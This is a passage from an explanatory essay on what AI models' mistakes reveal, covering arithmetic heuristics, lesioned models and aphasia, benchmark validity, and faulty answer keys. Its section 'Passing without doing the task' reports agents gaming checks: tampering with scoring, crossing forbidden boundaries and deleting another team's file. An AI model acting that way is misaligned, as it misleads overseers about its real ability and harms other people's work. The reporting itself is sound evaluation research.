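The rule also predicts mistakes in sums with no carry. In 256 + 142, the middle digits again add to 9, so the model may start its answer with 4 instead of 3. A pupil who forgets to carry would get this sum right. Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on five sets of 100 sums. The models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits added to 9, with or without a carry.

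The team got the idea for the rule from *probes*, simple programs trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. While the models were producing the first digit, the probes could identify the last digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They did notably better on the middle digit. This suggested that the models look one digit ahead and not much further, and the team then tested that idea with the five sets of sums.

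The overall scores match the rule less closely than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common, when 9 is the most common, produced by ten of the 100 possible pairs. If the digits are evenly spread, the rule should be right only about 95% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). Three of the four measured scores were above 97%, so the models may sometimes have picked up a little information about the last digit. The probes' results, which were slightly better than chance, also suggest this.

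Long chains of carries also cause errors in other models. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a tiny network, analysed in detail by Quirke and Barez, that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through every digit. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traces addition errors in leading reasoning models to carries and to digits misaligned by how the models split numbers into tokens.

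### Readable, but is it used?

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activity whether a sum appeared in a school textbook. The model might add the same way without that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activity that encodes it and see whether the answer changes.

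In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied calculations that Llama models solved in one format but not in another. They wrote each calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as computer code, and found a core set of heuristic neurons that the models used in all three formats. They then copied the activity of these neurons from a successful attempt into a failed attempt at the same calculation in another format. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

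The results suggest that the model uses the same neurons for word problems but fails to put them into the right state, whereas the errors alone might have suggested a separate and weaker method. However, the team copied activity from the later layers, where the answer is already readable, so the transfer may have supplied the answer along with the method. The repair shows that the rest of the model can use the right activity, but not that the model could have produced that activity from the word problem.

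Models may reuse arithmetic in tasks that don't look like arithmetic. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting the result to February. A person could get the same answer by counting through the months instead of adding.

### Models with known damage

Researchers can also damage a model in a known way and study the errors that follow. One team has compared such errors with those of people with *aphasia*, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. In a common test, people name pictures. Someone with aphasia who sees a cat may say "dog", which is related in meaning, or "mat", which sounds similar. They may also say a made-up word or give no name.

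In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (July 2026) added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model. They varied which layer they damaged, how much of it and how severely, and ran each of the resulting 4,000 settings 50 times. For each of 278 stroke survivors, they looked for the damaged version with the most similar picture-naming results. In 97.8% of cases, they found one that matched the person in at least six of seven response categories, within the variation expected when somebody retakes the test.

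A good match is less surprising when there are 200,000 damaged versions to choose from. When the team drew only five settings at random, they found a match this good for 34.9% of the people. The match rate was 25.8% for artificial profiles that kept the spread of each category but not the links between categories. The damaged models therefore captured something about which errors occur together, but much of the headline figure comes from searching so many versions.

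In a later study, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by checking whether the same pictures led to the same kinds of error in a language model and in 88 people with aphasia. They predicted that errors of meaning would match and errors of sound would not, because the model learned from written text and has no system for producing speech sounds. For six of eight response categories, including correct answers, the correlation across pictures was between about 0.32 and 0.50. For the other two, real words that only sounded like the right one and made-up words unlike it, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, neither reliably different from zero.

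The average similarity between the people's and the model's responses to a picture was 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. When the team left out failures to respond, the most common type of error was never the same for the people and the model. Both results are possible because the similarity score includes correct answers. Suppose people name a picture correctly 70% of the time, make errors of sound 20% and errors of meaning 10%. If the model gives unrelated words 20% of the time instead of making errors of sound, and otherwise matches the people, the similarity is still about 0.93.

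When the names were long, people and the model also agreed more about which pictures were hard, but their errors on those pictures became less alike. Long names may be hard for both, but for different reasons. Agreement about difficulty therefore may not reflect a shared strategy, and error consistency has the same weakness when some items are hard for everyone.

The team's explanation isn't settled either. The later paper says the model has no sound system at all, while the July paper reports that damage readily produces made-up words that sound like the right word. According to the July paper, the model has difficulty finding a *real* word by its sound. The July paper also cites work by Roll and colleagues on five damaged text-only models, whose symptoms were largely unlike human aphasia.

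In August, the team tested whether a model's errors can reveal damage when the researchers already know its location. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to infer the damage from a damaged model's responses, using the types of error, features of the written answers and the model's confidence. The network identified the exact layer 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and came within five layers 77.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for guessing. It was better at estimating how much of the layer the team had damaged, with a correlation of 0.77 between its estimates and the true amount.

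The team then applied the estimated damage to a fresh copy of the model, which closely reproduced the original error profile in 81.4% of cases. Naming the right layer made no reliable difference to the success rate. In a further test, choosing the layer at random lowered the rate from 79.9% to 62.8%, while replacing the estimated severity with an average lowered it to 42.4%. The errors were therefore better evidence of how badly the model was damaged than of where. Yang and colleagues had caused the damage themselves, so they had a record of its location and could see that explanations that reproduced the errors often named the wrong layer. Nobody has such a record for a stroke survivor, or for a model that learned its faults in ordinary training.

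## What do mistakes say about the capability a benchmark is said to measure?

People mostly judge models by their scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard tests with fixed scoring. A developer may report 90% on a benchmark of "reasoning" and conclude that its model reasons well. That conclusion depends on the benchmark's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability its designers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is something like intelligence or reasoning that nobody can observe directly.

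### From a score to a claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe how a benchmark's designers start with a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the final number matches the answer key.

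Reasoning back along this chain, from a score to a claim, requires several assumptions. The table shows how each could fail for GSM8K.

| Assumption | How it could fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The marking is right | The answer key contains mistakes | Recheck questions that strong models "miss" |
| The questions are a fair sample | Nearly all the numbers are small | Draw questions from a wider range |
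| Right answers come from the ability | The model remembers the answers or uses a shortcut | Compare its wrong answers with those that rival strategies predict |
| The claim names the right ability | The claim is about logic in general, but the questions need only school arithmetic | Compare scores with those on other tests of logic |

Error patterns mainly help test whether right answers come from the ability the benchmark is said to measure. They also help find mistakes in the answer key. They are less useful for the other two assumptions, because a model could solve every school problem by sound arithmetic and still be unable to follow a legal argument.

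Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures are approximate because when two experts read the same article, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

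In their review, Bean and colleagues recommend sorting a model's failures by cause. They count it in favour of the benchmark if most failures come from a weakness in the ability it is meant to measure. If most come from another demand, such as a strict answer format, the designers may need to change the test.

This check can miss a shortcut because it covers only errors. A pupil who always picks the longest decimal as the largest gets questions wrong because he doesn't understand decimals, so his errors would count in the test's favour. But if the longest number is usually the largest, most of his right answers come from the shortcut. Designers also need to ask which right answers the same strategy would produce.

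### A bias test that may measure reasoning

Another way to check a benchmark is to see which other benchmarks rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge test, but often they didn't. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, having the same scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

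These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge tests measure the same thing. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both grow with age, and stronger models likewise tend to do better on everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general effect.

Their most useful example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The options are "John", "Maria" and the correct answer, "not answerable". When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the order was closer to their order on reasoning tests than to their order on other bias tests. This makes sense, since a model could choose "John" because of a stereotype or because it failed to notice that the question has no answer.

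The wrong answers can help separate these causes. Suppose two models each miss 200 of 1,000 such questions. One gives the stereotyped answer in 104 of its errors and the other in 190. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second has a clear bias, provided the order of the names and options varies. BBQ includes a separate bias score, but developers more commonly report accuracy.

### Plotting success against demand

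Researchers can compare individual questions by what they require, rather than comparing whole benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 scales for rating questions, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Most scales cover an ability or a field of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science. One measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have seen a common question in training. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with those of five people.

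To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the team selected questions for which no other demand was rated higher. They calculated the model's success rate at each level of demand for this knowledge and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this was 4.3.

Unlike an average score, this number doesn't depend much on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the science questions right. If the test repeated its level-5 questions hundreds of times, that score would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the curve would stay the same.

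How a model's results vary across levels can also be informative. The table shows three invented models with the same average, assuming each level has the same number of questions.

| Results | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 98% | 92% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Flat | 64% | 62% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 60% |
| Jagged | 90% | 50% | 80% | 25% | 55% | 60% |

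A steep fall in a model's success rate as the rated demand rises suggests that this demand limits the model. A flat success rate suggests that something else decides whether it succeeds. The model may have memorised some of the answers, which would make those questions equally easy whatever their rating. Jagged results may come from a cue that helps at some levels, but also from bad ratings or too few questions. A fitted curve smooths out these jumps, so researchers should publish the points along with the curve.

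Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program for each of 15 models to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program rated success as more likely on the first about 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Using the model's average accuracy as the prediction would score only 50%, because every question would get the same forecast. The lower figure for new benchmarks may partly reflect a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models.

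Good predictions still don't show how a model finds its answers. In HANS, the pairs with the answer "yes" would probably get similar ratings to the pairs with the answer "no", yet models that relied on shared words failed only on the "no" pairs. The scales rate how demanding a question is, but they don't rate whether a cue agrees with the right answer, which determines whether a shortcut works.

### When the key is wrong

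Some of a model's apparent mistakes are due to errors in the test. In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT ran several leading models on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and rechecked every question that at least one model had missed. Of these 219 questions, they removed 110, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, and corrected the answers to 10 more. The other 99 were fine, so a mismatch between a model's answer and the answer key is a reason to check the question, but not to change the key automatically.

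Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 405B each made 45 errors on the original GSM8K test. On the corrected version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. Most of Claude's apparent errors had been faults in the test, so they were poor evidence of whether Claude relied on a shortcut.

Faulty questions also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a large sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. If every faulty MMLU question had a wrong answer key, a model that always chose the right answer would score 93.5%. To score higher, a model would have to choose some of the wrong answers that the key marks as correct.

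A model that often agrees with wrong answers in a benchmark's key may have memorised the test. Suppose a competent model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. It would then match a wrong key about 3% of the time, or on about one in 30 wrongly keyed questions. If it matched 12 of the 30, random errors would be a very poor explanation.

A model can also match a wrong answer key without having memorised it. The person who wrote the key may have fallen for a tempting option that the model also chooses. A model can also learn the same kind of mistake from other data. When Curtis Northcutt and colleagues studied wrong labels in image benchmarks in 2021, they found that larger networks tended to reproduce the wrong labels more than smaller ones did. The networks had learned from training pictures with similar labelling mistakes, so they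 could reproduce the wrong labels without having seen the test. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by writing new questions with the same tempting option. A model that had only memorised the old key should do better on these, while a model with the misconception should keep making the mistake.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the required answer is hard to guess. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix bugs from real software projects and automatic tests check the fixes. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had audited 138 of the tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59% of them. In one, a fix could pass only if it used a particular setting name that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 used that name anyway, and its written reasoning referred to the software's release notes. It may have remembered the notes rather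 than the benchmark, but either way its pass was poor evidence that it could fix an unfamiliar bug.

Researchers can also check for memorisation by writing a new test of the same kind. A team at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in 2024 with about 1,200 new problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, although many leading models showed little drop.

Auditors who recheck only the questions that models miss will overlook any incorrect answer in the key that all the models have memorised. They also tend to raise scores, since they correct only the marking errors that counted against a model. Rechecking a random sample of answers marked correct would reduce both problems.

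### Passing without doing the task

Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. A program often checks the result, and an agent may find a way to satisfy the program without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, a shortcut in which the cue comes from the checking program.

Deliberately wrong tests can reveal whether a model puts passing the tests ahead of following instructions. In 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the automatic tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. On one set of altered bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. An agent might pass because it mistook the tests for the real instructions, but it would still have put the tests ahead of the written instructions.

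In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company repeated each version of a scenario five times. It counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, crossed a forbidden boundary or reached a goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

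The table shows some of the rates. The last column shows what they would imply for a model that passed 60% of the tasks on another benchmark, if it cheated equally often there.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Possible share of tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 59% to 60% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 52% to 60% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 41% to 60% |
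| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 0% to 37% |

The ranges are wide because an agent can cheat and still fail, so subtracting the cheating rate from a score doesn't correct it. The rates may also differ on other benchmarks, since Gray Swan designed its scenarios to measure cheating.

To correct a score, researchers need to know how many of the passes involved cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Earlier audits found far less cheating, in one case in 3.4% of successful runs, but they covered different models and may have missed some. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs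 on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more.

When a model cheats to pass a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task legitimately. The fairest remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Asking the model not to cheat helps less. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

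The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. More capable models were not more likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop, so testers can't apply a standard correction for cheating based on how capable a model is.

A model's cheating rate also depends on the test conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that the organisers would accept any work that passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. If agents can read each other's work, a hundred cheated runs may therefore all come from one discovery, and researchers shouldn't count them as independent errors.

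### Too few errors to read

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes to study. A model that scores 98% on 100 questions has made only two. Suppose both wrong answers are lures for a suspected shortcut. At the rates used in the earlier eight-error example, this result is about seven times as probable under the shortcut as under random slips (2.7²), but only 1.3 times as probable as under carelessness. Either error could also be a mistake in the answer key.

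A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median model. Saturation can have causes other than ability. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic called the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench saturated, with pass rates near 100%, without reporting an audit for cheating.

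One way to get more errors is to add questions of the same kind, but at 98% accuracy it takes about 2,500 questions to get 50 errors. Harder questions produce errors at a higher rate, but often because they require something new. If a model gets 98% on school maths and 60% on university maths, its errors on the university questions may come from theorems it never learned, and may not be much evidence of how it solved the school problems.

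Altered items avoid this problem if they are about as hard as the originals but separate the cue from the right answer. In the counting test with altered pictures, for example, Sonnet 5 made about 17 errors on the 554 ordinary pictures and about 290 on the altered ones, as calculated from its accuracy.

### What should an evaluation report include?

Most reports give only a score. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* notes that studies of benchmark performance almost never test whether a model answers consistently or how it reaches its answers. Readers can't recover an error pattern from an average score, so a report should include the model's answer to every question. With these answers, others can look for lures, calculate error consistency and find questions whose answer keys need checking.

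The researchers should also name rival strategies before they see the results, and include diagnostic items that distinguish them. A dispute in infant psychology shows why. In 2007, researchers showed babies one puppet helping a climber up a hill and another pushing it down, and reported that the babies preferred the helper. Another team noticed in 2012 that the climber had bounced only in the scenes with the helper. When they moved the bouncing to the other scenes, babies preferred the puppet that pushed. The dispute continued until 2024, when a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. If the first team had listed "likes bouncing" as a rival explanation, they could have tested it from the start.

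Repeated runs show whether errors are stable. A model that scores 90% on 100 questions might miss the same ten every time or a different ten on each run. Stable errors suggest a lasting cause, such as a shortcut, a gap in knowledge or a wrong answer key, while changing errors suggest slips. For agents, a report should also state how many successful runs involved cheating and how the researchers checked for it.

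All this takes time and money. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on H200s, specialised AI chips, with at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark. Five runs instead of one would take roughly five times as long. Kouremetis's study required a separate audit of 1,518 runs, which would take a person about 126 hours at five minutes each. Some of the work needn't be repeated, because Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers. Someone with a new benchmark can run a few of the same models on it and compare the results.

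The harder problem is that published questions can end up in training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, but outsiders then can't check the answer keys or suggest other explanations for the errors. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions back, which lets researchers publish the rest. For the private questions, researchers can still report whether each answer was correct, matched a particular lure or was wrong in some other way. Outsiders could use these labels to compare models, but they would have to trust the researchers' choice of lures.

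Private questions are also hard to keep secret during testing. Many leading models run only on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the questions there. Unless the developer agrees not to keep them, the testers may need new questions for the next model.
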